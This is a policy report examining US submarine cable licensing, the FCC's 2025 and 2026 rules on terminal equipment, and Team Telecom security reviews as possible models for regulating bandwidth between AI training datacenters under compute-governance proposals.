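# Telecom licensing and submarine cable review as models for governing bandwidth between AI datacenters

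## Why look to telecom law for rules on AI datacenter links?

Telecommunications law governs who may build and run data cables, and on what terms. In the United States, a company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it may bring a submarine cable ashore. Security officials review the cable's owners and route, and companies that hold capacity on it report that capacity every year. These rules developed around telephone and internet traffic, but AI developers now run the same kind of fiber between their datacenters so that chips in different cities can train one model together. Some AI governance researchers have proposed limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A government that adopted such limits would need to know which sites are connected, how fast the connections are, and who can activate more capacity. Telecom regulators have long experience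 with such questions.

In this report, a datacenter link is a communications connection between two AI datacenters, whoever owns the fiber. An interconnect rule is a legal limit, license condition or reporting duty that applies to the bandwidth of such links. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second.

### One model, several sites

Several AI laws base their requirements on how much computation is used to train a model. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps), and California's SB 53 applies to developers who exceed 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) observes that many such measures work only if the authorities know where the large clusters of chips are. Very large clusters are hard to hide because they need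 so much power and land, so a rule that limits or licenses individual sites looks attractive.

However, a training run can be spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs (the processors that do most AI training). The run would be a hundred times larger than the one behind Grok 4, the largest at the time of writing. According to Rahman's summary, it would use 23 datacenters along 4,800 km of fiber. If they shared the power evenly, each would draw about 435 megawatts, so a hypothetical cap of 500 megawatts per site would not stop the run.

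Operators say they have begun to work this way, on a smaller scale. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fiber between two of its AI datacenters, and quotes a manager at the company who calls them "a network of sites supporting that one job". GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Microsoft attributes the distance to the availability of land and power, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing what a single facility can supply. Neither Microsoft announcement gives a data rate between the two sites.

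Other companies do give figures. DriveNets (2026), a network supplier, reports that the operator WhiteFiber runs two clusters 52 miles apart as one. The connection between them was validated at 111.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s; a terabit is a thousand gigabits). Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) mentions 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions (a petabit is a thousand terabits) but gives no distances. An Oracle architect told an industry panel that links of this type run from 10 km to thousands of kilometers, according to RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026). These companies are describing their own networks and products, so their performance claims deserve some discount. NVIDIA at least published a comparison. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 3,072 GPUs, first in one datacenter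 and then across two about 1,000 km apart. Training across two datacenters reached over 96% of the single-datacenter throughput.

The case for limiting bandwidth rests on how much data the sites must exchange during training. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. Each step gives every site a gradient, a list with one suggested correction per parameter, and the sites must average their gradients before taking the next step. The gradient is about as large as the model. For 340 billion parameters at two bytes each, that comes to 680 gigabytes, or 5.4 terabits. An 800 Gbit/s connection moves this in about seven seconds, while a 25 Gbit/s connection takes more than three and a half minutes. A large training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times.

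Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, needs far less bandwidth than training, since little more than text goes in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this difference to propose "pods" of chips with fast connections inside and slow ones outside. The outside connections would be slow enough that a large training run might take 100 times longer, while inference could continue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes both fixed pods and a more flexible design, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. Both papers propose limits on connections between chips, and the same reasoning applied to whole buildings would limit the links between datacenters.

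A serious objection is that newer training methods send less data. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains alone for a number of steps and then sends only the accumulated change. With 100 steps between exchanges, total traffic falls by a factor of 100, and the three-and-a-half-minute transfer over the 25 Gbit/s connection above would happen once every 100 steps. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also removes most of the waiting: a central program merges updates from the sites that have reported and lets slower ones catch up later. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model was trained this way across four US regions on connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) had already warned that such methods may rapidly weaken bandwidth caps, and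 Rahman judges caps likely ineffective.

How much this matters depends partly on scale. Twelve billion parameters is small next to NVIDIA's 340 billion, and operators still pay for terabits where gigabits would supposedly do, which suggests that the extra bandwidth is useful to them. An interconnect rule would probably first constrain companies that train openly, at full speed, in large known buildings. It looks weak against someone who hides many small groups of chips behind ordinary internet connections.

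### Fiber, light and who controls them

In a link between two datacenters, terminal equipment in one building turns the electrical signals of the local network into light. The light travels through a fiber pair, one strand for each direction, with amplifiers along the way if the route is long. Similar equipment in the second building turns the light back into electrical signals. An operator decides what equipment to install and what traffic to carry.

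These parts can belong to different companies. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the fiber company Zayo will build, own and operate more than 8,000 miles of new cable, with Nvidia as a customer for capacity. Microsoft built some of the fiber for its AI network and repurposed other fiber it had acquired years before. Dark fiber connects WhiteFiber's two clusters, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a notice from WEKA, one of WhiteFiber's suppliers.

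Dark fiber is installed fiber with no light on it, which the buyer or lessee equips and operates. An indefeasible right of use (IRU) is a long-term contractual right to dark fiber, or to capacity that is already lit, on someone else's cable. A company with an IRU in dark fiber controls the link for most practical purposes but owns none of the cable, so a register of cable owners would not list that company.

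Lit capacity is the data rate that the equipment now installed on a fiber can carry. It can change a great deal while the fiber stays the same, because operators send many wavelengths (colors) of light down one strand, each with its own stream of data. Suppose a company lights a fiber pair with 10 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, for a total of 8 Tbit/s. A year later it installs equipment for 30 more, and the same pair carries 32 Tbit/s. The company did this work in equipment rooms at the two ends, and perhaps at amplifier sites in between, without laying new cable. A permit for the fiber alone therefore does not limit the bandwidth. US regulators have faced the same problem with submarine cables, and they now look at the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which converts between optical and electrical signals at each end, as well as the cable.

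WhiteFiber's 111.2 Tbit/s equals 139 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, or four fiber pairs if each pair holds 40 wavelengths. Meta's range would take 500 to 1,500 such pairs, a much larger construction project.

Even when a link's capacity is published, outsiders can be unsure what it is. In July 2026, DriveNets gave 111.2 Tbit/s for clusters 52 miles apart. By late September, WEKA was giving 136 Tbit/s over 83 km of dark fiber for what appears to be the same link. WhiteFiber may have added equipment, or the two suppliers may count capacity differently. Capacity also doesn't show how much traffic a link carries. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) describes a vendor's test of two training sites 50 km apart. The link could carry 800 Gbit/s in each direction, but the engineers expected traffic to average about 200 Gbit/s. Training traffic comes in bursts, so the average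 understates the speed the job uses.

### How one draft treaty counts linked chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write networking into a legal definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Their draft, from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every "covered chip cluster".

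A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, the H100 being an NVIDIA chip that serves as the unit. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three tests:

- they stand in the same place;
- the bandwidth between their separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together", at whatever speed.

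Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, but still slow enough to make it hard to spread training over many small groups of chips. The commentary on the treaty's website, If Anyone Builds It, explains the choice of 16 H100s. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, which few hobbyists would spend.

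The treaty uses the 25 Gbit/s figure to decide which chips count as one cluster, not to limit the speed of links. A US executive order of 2023 used 100 Gbit/s in much the same way, and the proposed reporting rule that followed it used 300 Gbit/s. A single wavelength of 800 Gbit/s is 32 times the treaty figure, so any link like those DriveNets or Meta describes would make the chips at its two ends one cluster. This changes little for big sites, because each is already a covered cluster, but it matters more for small ones. Two rooms some miles apart with ten H100s each would meet the bandwidth test over a 40 Gbit/s connection, and together exceed the limit of 16, but would not meet it over a 10 Gbit/s connection. They would meet the third test at either speed if they shared a job, but an inspector would then have to prove what the chips were doing.

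MIRI has since changed the text because of that difficulty. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that an evader could keep thousands of GPUs in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny any connection to the rest. The revised definition, from April 2026, keeps the 25 Gbit/s figure but also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total on 16 H100s. The web version of the treaty, *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It site, has the same bandwidth figure but still lacked the memory test in June 2026.

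Article VII of the treaty in the web text of *If Anyone Builds It* allows the body that runs the treaty to restrict the bandwidth and latency (delay) between chips, or between chips and their datacenter network, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

### Three telecom controls and five tasks

Telecom law offers three controls that officials already operate. A company needs a US cable landing license to land or operate a submarine cable connected to the United States. Team Telecom, a committee of executive-branch departments, reviews communications licenses for national-security and law-enforcement risks and may seek security commitments from the applicant. License holders and carriers also file an annual capacity report telling the FCC what submarine cable capacity they hold.

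Telecom licensing and submarine cable review were not designed for AI. Whether they could serve as models depends on how well each performs five tasks that an effective rule on links between AI datacenters would involve.

1. Find the links. An authority has to know which AI datacenters have a connection and who operates it. On land this may be harder than it sounds. Casper gives Zayo's North American network as 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 route miles, which works out at about 143 strands side by side on an average route. A datacenter link can consist of two of them.

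2. Learn their capacity. The useful facts are the number of fiber pairs, the lit capacity today, and how much more the operator could light without new construction. Figures also have to follow one counting method, or the authority will be left with the puzzle of 111.2 and 136.

3. Approve new ones. The law must say what counts as new: a cable, a lease of existing strands, or an upgrade from 10 wavelengths to 40. If only construction triggers approval, a company that repurposes old fiber never has to ask.

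4. Attach conditions. These might include a ceiling on lit capacity, notice before an upgrade, or access for inspectors to the equipment at both ends. They are worth little if the license holder owns the cable and a customer with an IRU runs the equipment.

5. Detect and punish breaches. An operator can exceed a ceiling by installing a few more units in a locked room, with nothing to see from outside, so the authority needs some means of checking that does not rely on the operator's word. The penalty then has to matter to a company that can afford a gigawatt of AI chips.

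## How does a US cable landing license work?

Under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, nobody may land or operate a submarine cable connected to the United States without a written license. Earlier federal law had mostly protected cables from damage. The Act gave the licensing power to the President, and Executive Order 10530 passed it to the FCC in 1954. The FCC still needs the State Department's approval before it grants or revokes a license. It may also ask other departments for advice, and Team Telecom conducts its reviews at this stage.

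The government may withhold or revoke a license, after notice and a hearing, if doing so would:

- help secure the right to land or operate cables in foreign countries;
- help maintain the rights or interests of the United States or its citizens in foreign countries; or
- promote the security of the United States.

Officials can use the grounds that concern foreign countries to bargain. For example, the FCC could refuse a license for a cable from a country that kept American cable companies out. The Act also allows license terms that keep rates and service "just and reasonable". The FCC's recent rules rely mainly on the security ground, which comes up throughout *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the agency's June 4 draft of this year's order. An interconnect rule for submarine links would probably need to rely on the same ground.

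### Which cables and which companies

A cable needs a license if it connects the US mainland, Alaska, Hawaii or a US territory with a foreign country or with one another. A cable along a single stretch of coast also needs one if its route leaves US territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles out. CustomsMobile's *General requirements*, an online copy of the regulation, gives the full list. A cable from California to Hawaii therefore needs a license, as does a cable from Virginia to Florida if it runs beyond the 12-mile limit. A link over land, such as Microsoft's between Wisconsin and Atlanta, does not need one.

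The FCC reads the 1921 Act as requiring a license whether or not a cable serves the public. Much of telecom law, by contrast, applies only to common carriers, which are companies that offer communications service to the public and owe duties that private networks do not. Private cables matter more than they once did. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of all used international capacity in 2020, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by the FCC. If one of them laid a cable between AI datacenters in Oregon and Japan and used it only for its own data, the company would need the same license as a telephone company.

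A cable often has several owners, and not all of them have to apply. Under the current rule, given in CustomsMobile's *Applicant/licensee requirements*, the applicants must include any company that controls a US landing station and any other company that owns or controls at least 5% of the cable and uses its US end. The older rule, described in the FCC's *SCL-LIC Instructions* (2024), also covered any company that owned a landing station without controlling it.

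The 5% ownership threshold can exempt part-owners of large cables. Suppose the owners of a cable hold shares in proportion to their fiber pairs. On a cable with eight pairs, the owner of one pair has a 12.5% share and must hold a license if it uses the US end. On a cable with 24 pairs, the owner of one pair has about 4.2% and does not need a license, although its pair may carry just as much data. A rule for AI datacenter links would work better with a threshold in terabits per second than with one based on ownership shares.

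### From application to expiry

An application describes the cable in some detail. For each segment, the applicant states the number of fiber pairs and the design capacity, which is the most that the cable's planners expect it to carry. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also asks for the location of:

- every landing station, in the United States and abroad, and every beach manhole, where the undersea part meets the land part;
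- the centers from which staff run the network and watch over its security, including backups;
- the equipment that feeds power into the cable;
- the places where the SLTE connects to networks on land.

An applicant that does not yet have exact locations can give a general description, but must supply the exact locations at least 90 days before construction. It must also name any service providers under the influence of a foreign adversary, meaning a government on a federal list that includes China and Russia.

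This information would answer several of an AI regulator's questions about a datacenter link, but it describes the cable as planned. Lit capacity can be far lower than design capacity in the early years and may exceed it later, when better equipment becomes available. Officials also learn more from the application about the owners than about the customers who will later light some of the fiber.

A license expires 25 years after the cable enters service, according to the FCC's 2024 instructions, and the holder can apply to renew it. During that time, the holder must apply to modify the license, for example to add a landing point, and must apply again before selling the license or transferring control of the company. A reorganization that leaves the same people in control requires only a notification. Separate rules apply to a holder that plans to become affiliated with a foreign telecom carrier.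 A new connection between two licensed cables also needs approval because it can create a route that neither application described.

In 2021, the owners of ARCOS-1, an existing cable system, applied to modify their license to add a segment between the United States and Cuba. Team Telecom recommended that the FCC deny the application. According to the FCC, one reason was that a Cuban state company would have held an indefeasible right of use (IRU) on the new segment. An application can therefore fail because of a customer as well as an owner, if officials know about the customer in time.

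### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), adopted on August 7 and published in October, was the first comprehensive update of the submarine cable rules in 25 years. It created a presumption against licensing any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, though an applicant may try to overcome it. The order also requires cybersecurity and physical security plans, and certifications about equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's register of products and services that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security.

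The next order built on two parts of the 2025 order. The FCC defined a "submarine cable system" as extending up to and including the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) at each end. It also barred license holders from signing indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) or capacity leases that would let a company controlled by a foreign adversary install, own or manage its own SLTE. Existing arrangements could continue.

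All other customers with their own SLTE remained outside the licensing system. In a notice from the same day, the FCC (2025) proposed to bring them in. The FCC knew little about these customers, so the order included a one-time information collection in which cable license holders would name the companies that own or run SLTE on their cables.

The FCC adopted the second order on June 25, 2026, before it had collected that information. Its announcement (FCC, 2026) described SLTE as one of the most vulnerable parts of submarine cable networks. Under the order, owners and operators of SLTE become license holders. The order also restricts equipment and outside service providers with ties to foreign adversaries. Applications that meet ten security standards are presumptively exempt from Team Telecom's review. The final rule, published on July 27 (FCC, 2026), confirms the licensing requirement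 and the blanket license. The legal reasoning below comes from the June 4 draft.

### Why lighting the fiber counts as operating the cable

The 1921 Act requires a company to have a license to "land or operate" a submarine cable, but it defines neither verb. The FCC consulted a 1921 dictionary, which defines "operate" as "to cause to perform certain work". It also noted that a 1920 version of the bill would have required a license only to land a cable, and that Congress added "or operate" the following year. The FCC concludes that Congress meant to cover more than the company that brings the cable ashore.

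A fiber carries no data without submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) at its ends. The FCC therefore considers SLTE the most critical part of the system and believes that running it amounts to running the cable.

This matters because cable owners no longer always run the SLTE. Today the buyer of an IRU in a dark fiber pair lights it with its own SLTE, monitors the traffic and decides where to route it, while the cable owner maintains and repairs the fiber. The buyer can also resell part of its capacity to another company with its own SLTE. Several companies can share one pair, with each taking a band of wavelengths as a "virtual fiber pair". If only the cable's owners needed licenses, 32 companies without licenses could light a cable with eight pairs and four bands per pair.

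According to the FCC, each of these companies "operates" the cable to the extent that it controls its own fiber or band of wavelengths. The agency cites two court decisions about local telephone competition in support. In 2012, a federal appeals court agreed with the FCC that phone companies operate a fiber-optic cable when they activate dark fiber with their own equipment. In 2009, a district court read "operate" as requiring some level of control or management over the cable.

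The argument also determines where a submarine cable ends. In 1921, cables ended at the beach or in a building near it. Submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) can now be in a datacenter well inland, and the FCC treats the cable as continuing over land until it reaches that equipment. An AI datacenter a hundred miles from the sea could therefore legally contain the end of a submarine cable. The 1921 Act covers only submarine cables, so whether similar reasoning could support a rule for fiber that runs entirely over land is a separate question.

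The FCC does not count a company as operating SLTE if it only owns the datacenter or landing station that houses the equipment, because only the equipment's owner has the technical means to access the traffic. A company that owns SLTE and leases it to someone else does count, because it may still be able to monitor, upgrade or shut down the equipment remotely, regardless of what the lease allows.

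The table applies the rules to an imaginary cable from Virginia to Spain. None of the companies has ties to a foreign adversary.

| Company | License under the rule in force now? | License under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A controls the landing station in Virginia | Yes | Yes |
| B owns 10% of the cable and uses the US end | Yes | Yes |
| C owns 3% and relies on A's SLTE | No | No |
| D has an IRU in a dark pair and runs its own SLTE in an inland datacenter | No | Yes, a blanket license |
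| E owns that datacenter and gives D space and power | No | No |
| F leases one lit wavelength from A and has no SLTE | No | No |

An interconnect rule would most need to reach D, because D decides how much equipment to install and so sets the lit capacity of its fiber pair. F may use a lot of bandwidth without a license, but A, which runs the equipment that provides it, has one.

It is hard to predict how well the argument would do in court. The FCC's point about dark fiber is persuasive, because D has something very close to a cable of its own. But the Act covers operating a "submarine cable", and the FCC has to read that as including a small part of one. The draft goes further and counts any function relating to a cable, "material or otherwise", as operating it. Taken literally, this might include a contractor who maintains the power supply, although the FCC does not propose to license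 such people. The court decisions help only a little, since both interpreted "operate" in the FCC's own telephone rules, and the appeals court's opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The FCC also acknowledges that the Act is the same as it was twenty years ago, when the agency did not license these companies, but says that the technology has changed. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

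The FCC has a fallback if it loses on this point. The draft says that even if SLTE owners did not operate the cable, the agency would choose to make cable license holders track the SLTE on their cables and seek approval for it. The duty would then fall on A instead of D. This would not require a new reading of "operate", because A already holds a license and the FCC can attach conditions to it.

### A license without an application

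Ordinarily, an applicant files for a license and waits for the FCC's decision. With a blanket license, the FCC authorizes a whole class of operators by rule, and they must follow certain conditions but never apply individually. This blanket license covers all current and future owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) on cables landing in the United States, except those that already hold a license or have to apply for one. The State Department approved the whole class in one letter dated May 6, 2026.

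SLTE owners face lighter conditions than cable owners. Under the FCC draft, they must mainly obey the agency's rules, file the annual capacity report, and maintain a plan for cybersecurity and physical security. The agency decided not to require approval, for now, when an SLTE owner sells its license or changes hands. The draft's summary of the conditions mentions no limit on capacity and no need for permission to upgrade, so D could go from 10 wavelengths to 40 and just report the new figure.

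The FCC bars companies from using the blanket license if they would face a presumption against them when applying for an ordinary license, because of either their ties to a foreign adversary or their past conduct, which the rules call "character". Companies under a foreign adversary's control that already have SLTE on a cable when the rules take effect must file a special annual report about that equipment, which suggests the FCC does not plan to disconnect them all at once.

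The FCC rejected several requests for further exceptions. A trade association for cable television and internet companies wanted to exempt trusted American operators, and Alaska's telecom association wanted to exempt submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) on purely domestic cables. The FCC replied that a company under a foreign adversary's control could own SLTE on a cable from the mainland to Hawaii as easily as on any other. The Submarine Cable Coalition supported a blanket license but asked for a separate type of license tied to the equipment instead of the cable, which the FCC also refused. Under the order, the blanket license is a cable landing license, so the government would presumably need one of the grounds listed in the Act and the State Department's approval to revoke it.

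A regulator of AI datacenters could use this method to put conditions on every operator in a class with one rule, without a queue of applications or a delay to new links. But the regulator may not learn who the operators are. The FCC expects the blanket license to make it aware of everyone who installs SLTE, but if a company files nothing when it starts operating, the FCC learns about it only if the company submits its annual report or a cable owner names it. A blanket interconnect rule would work better if operators at least had to register.

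### The dispute over licensing SLTE

The FCC received 12 comments, 7 replies and 18 later submissions on its 2025 proposal. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported the proposal. In a letter of January 7, 2026, DHS described SLTE owners as "fundamentally involved in the operation of the cable", however small their share of it, and warned that they could install equipment that affects how the cable works. Team Telecom had argued earlier that a company controlled by a foreign adversary could, without any review, light its own fiber and have nearly the same connection to the United States as if it had built a cable.

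Anthropic, the AI developer, also argued for licensing, in a letter of January 22 that the FCC quotes at length. It wrote that hostile owners of SLTE or fiber could "power down infrastructure supporting AI workloads", or slow or reroute traffic just enough to make it useless for a demanding job without cutting it off. Encryption would not fully solve the problem. Operators commonly encrypt the link between two datacenters, but the encryption begins and ends at the SLTE, so whoever runs the SLTE may be able to see the data unencrypted or obtain the keys. Anthropic also proposed extra requirements for SLTE license holders to address risks that depend on who owns or controls outside service providers.

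These risks are greatest for a company like F, which rents capacity on someone else's equipment. An AI developer that runs its own SLTE is less exposed, except to physical damage or a tap on the fiber. In the passages the FCC quotes, Anthropic raises concerns about sabotage and interception but does not ask for limits on how much data AI developers may send. Its technical point is still useful for an interconnect rule, because if an SLTE owner can throttle a link between datacenters, a legal limit on bandwidth could be set on the same equipment.

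Microsoft and most of the industry groups opposed the plan, arguing that owning SLTE is not the same as operating a cable. The International Connectivity Coalition, which speaks for companies with large investments in submarine cables, said that a customer's SLTE is physically and logically separate from the rest of the system and "can only affect their own traffic". Microsoft made a similar point about fiber pairs and wavelengths. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted to limit licensing to companies with "material operational control". The industry's argument contradicts DHS's claim that a single SLTE owner can affect how the cable works, and the passages in the draft give both sides' assertions but don't describe any incident. Even if the industry is right, espionage remains a concern, because a hostile operator confined to one fiber pair can still read what passes over that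 pair.

The opponents also thought the FCC had solved the problem in 2025, when it barred license holders from signing deals that let foreign adversaries run their own SLTE. Crosslake Fiber, a cable operator, added that the older deals would expire in time. The FCC answered that the ban applies to license holders and not to their customers. In the example above, A may not give a dark pair to a company under a foreign adversary's control, but A may sell the pair to D, and D may then resell half of it to that company. This is a real gap, although the FCC could have narrowed it by requiring A to forbid such resale in its contract with D. The 2026 order adds that requirement for companies on the Covered List but leaves the 2025 ban unchanged for other companies under a foreign adversary's control.

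The other main complaint was regulatory burden. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association whose members include telecom and internet companies, asked for clear rules tied to specific risks, and for oversight of SLTE that would not copy the system for cable owners. Others warned of delays to new connections. The blanket license addresses much of this complaint because no one has to wait for approval.

In a letter of February 27, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecom policy, accepted that licensing SLTE owners would improve security but asked the FCC to consider less costly ways to achieve this. It suggested exempting existing operators, having operators simply notify the FCC, or giving trusted vendors lighter treatment. The FCC rejected notification, saying it would be impractical to enforce, of little use without a license,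 and more burdensome than a blanket license. The blanket license is less burdensome on the first day, when it requires nothing of owners, but that is a weak reason to reject notification altogether. The FCC could have granted every SLTE owner a license by rule and also required a one-page notice of its name and location. On trusted vendors, the FCC said it would wait for the results of its information collection.

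### What is in force now

Many of these rules require new paperwork, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget must review before the public has to comply. The FCC has therefore put the rules into effect in stages. As of early October 2026, their status is as follows.

- **Since November 26, 2025:** the first part of the 2025 rules, including the definition of a submarine cable system and the ban on deals that give foreign adversaries their own SLTE.
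- **Since July 8, 2026:** the rest of the 2025 rules. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026) lists section 1.70003 on who must hold a license, and the sections on applications, modifications, transfers, renewals and capacity reports.
- **Since September 25, 2026:** a small part of the 2026 rules. According to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date* (2026), these are some new definitions, an addition to the general requirements, a change to the FCC's internal procedures and minor edits.
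- **No date yet:** most of the 2026 rules, including the amended section 1.70003, which contains the licensing requirement for SLTE owners and operators.

The draft ties the blanket license to the amended section 1.70003, but the 2025 version, which covers landing stations and 5% owners, is still in force. It therefore appears that no SLTE owner holds a blanket license yet. D needs no license today. The last of the 2025 rules took effect eleven months after the FCC adopted them, and at the same pace D would become a license holder around May 2027.

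The FCC is asking what further conditions to place on SLTE owners. INCOMPAS (2026) responded on August 26 that the agency should first carry out the information collection it promised a year earlier, and in the meantime clarify whom the blanket license covers. INCOMPAS also objected to making cable license holders police the SLTE owners on their cables.

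## What does a national-security review of a cable decide?

When a company applies for a cable landing license, Team Telecom considers whether the cable could help a foreign government spy on Americans, disrupt communications or hinder law enforcement. The committee then advises the FCC to grant the license, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. Some conditions would be useful in an interconnect rule, because they let officials inspect equipment at short notice and require the operator to be able to cut traffic within a day. However, the reviewers focus mainly on who can reach the data on a cable, and much less on how much data it can carry.

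### Members, questions and deadlines

Team Telecom is the informal name for the committee that assesses foreign participation in US telecommunications services. It took its present form in April 2020, when the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) replaced an earlier review process. The Attorney General chairs the committee, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are its other members. Eleven more officials advise them, including the Secretaries of State and Commerce.

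A review begins when the FCC refers an application to Team Telecom, which sends the applicant questions. The 120-day limit for an initial review starts only when Team Telecom's chair decides that the answers are complete. Meanwhile, the Director of National Intelligence has up to 30 days to write a threat assessment. If Team Telecom finds a risk that its standard conditions would not remove, it can take another 90 days for a secondary assessment.

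The executive order does not list the review questions but directed the committee's members to agree on them in a memorandum. The agreements that Google and Meta later signed suggest that reviewers want to know who owns the cable, who made each piece of equipment, who can enter the equipment rooms, and where the cable joins other networks. The committee may also question anyone else it needs to, which could include a customer with an IRU.

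After its review, the committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend denial, or recommend approval if the applicant accepts a mitigation agreement. This agreement is a set of security commitments that becomes a condition of the license. To recommend conditions or denial, the committee needs a written analysis and "credible evidence" of a risk. Members vote if they cannot agree, and the chair breaks ties. The advisors have 21 days to oppose a denial or any non-standard conditions.

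The FCC makes the final decision. Team Telecom can also vote to review a license the FCC has already granted, and then recommend new conditions or revocation. An AI regulator would want a similar power, because training methods are changing quickly and a bandwidth limit that works today may be useless in three years.

Reviews can last much longer than the two stages' combined 210 days, because the time limit does not run while officials wait for the applicant's first answers. The application for Meta's Anjana cable has a file number from April 2023. The license was still pending in December 2025, when the FCC (2025) let Meta start service under a provisional agreement with Team Telecom. Interim permission could also spare datacenter operators a long wait, though officials may find it harder to refuse a link once a company depends on it.

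### How Pacific Light lost its Hong Kong landing

The best-known review concerned the Pacific Light Cable Network, which Google and Facebook (now Meta) proposed in 2017 (Los Angeles Times, 2021). The cable would have connected Los Angeles with Hong Kong, with stops in Taiwan and the Philippines (Venable, *Doing Business Via the Internet with Hong Kong or Elsewhere in Asia*, 2020). Google and Meta each owned one of its six fiber pairs, and a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), owned the other four. Dr. Peng, a Chinese telecom firm, held a majority of PLDC (Fortune, 2020).

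Data Center Dynamics reported that the owners had laid most of the 12,800 km cable by the time Team Telecom made its recommendation. The three departments had already agreed in April 2020 to let Google operate the segment to Taiwan for six months under a provisional agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Clears on Google's Application*.

On June 17, 2020, Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the connection to Hong Kong and the participation of PLDC and Dr. Peng. Its main reason, quoted in Fortune, was that a landing station in Hong Kong "would expose U.S. communications traffic to collection by the PRC". The committee supported the connections to Taiwan and the Philippines, provided that the American owners first signed mitigation agreements. NTIA's *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020) summarizes the advice.

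The applicants withdrew shortly afterwards, so the committee's advice was enough to end the Hong Kong plan. According to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*, subsidiaries of Google and Meta then filed a new application covering only Taiwan and the Philippines. The FCC referred it to Team Telecom on September 11, 2020. According to a later FCC notice, the committee proposed conditions in October 2021, and NTIA filed the signed agreements on December 16, 2021, 15 months after the referral.

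The new application left out PLDC's four fiber pairs. If all six pairs could carry the same amount, the United States lost access to two-thirds of the cable's potential capacity. Officials objected to who owned the four pairs and where they landed, and were not trying to limit bandwidth.

### What Google and Meta agreed to

The Justice Department's *National Security Agreement* with Meta is nearly identical to its *National Security Agreement* with Google. The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense are also parties to both.

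Each company must be able to interrupt traffic to and from the United States, "in whole or in part", within 24 hours of notice by disconnecting circuits at the landing station or elsewhere in the country. It must also set up its systems so that it can suspend the optical signal altogether. Google's duty covers the whole cable system, while Meta's covers only its own segment to the Philippines.

The words "in part" are important for an interconnect rule. Suppose a datacenter link runs 40 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s over one fiber pair, or 32 Tbit/s in total. If the operator switched off 30 of them, 8 Tbit/s would remain, which might be enough for inference and ordinary business but too slow for a large training run. The clause only requires the companies to be able to interrupt traffic. It does not list the circumstances in which officials may demand an interruption, or give a company any way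 to appeal. A rule that could stop an expensive training run would need to include both.

**Where the cable may connect.** Neither agreement authorizes the use of fiber pairs that begin or end in Hong Kong. Google may not connect its segment directly to a cable between Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Meta may not connect its segment directly to one between the Philippines and Hong Kong. Both must also avoid any other arrangement that is "the equivalent of a direct fiber pair" from the United States to Hong Kong.

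The ban on equivalents stops an operator from getting around the restriction by landing its fiber in Taiwan and joining it to a second cable there. Similarly, an interconnect rule that prohibited a fast link between two datacenters should also prohibit the companies from routing that link through a third building. The agreements do not stop ordinary internet traffic from reaching Hong Kong over other networks, and an interconnect rule could also leave ordinary traffic alone.

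Officials may inspect the cable's facilities on 48 hours' notice, or 10 days' notice for Meta's facilities abroad. In urgent cases they can come without warning, and the company must give them access within 24 hours of the request. They are entitled to access any information, sites and staff they need to check compliance. Once a year they may also demand an outside audit at the company's expense, with an auditor and a method that they approve.

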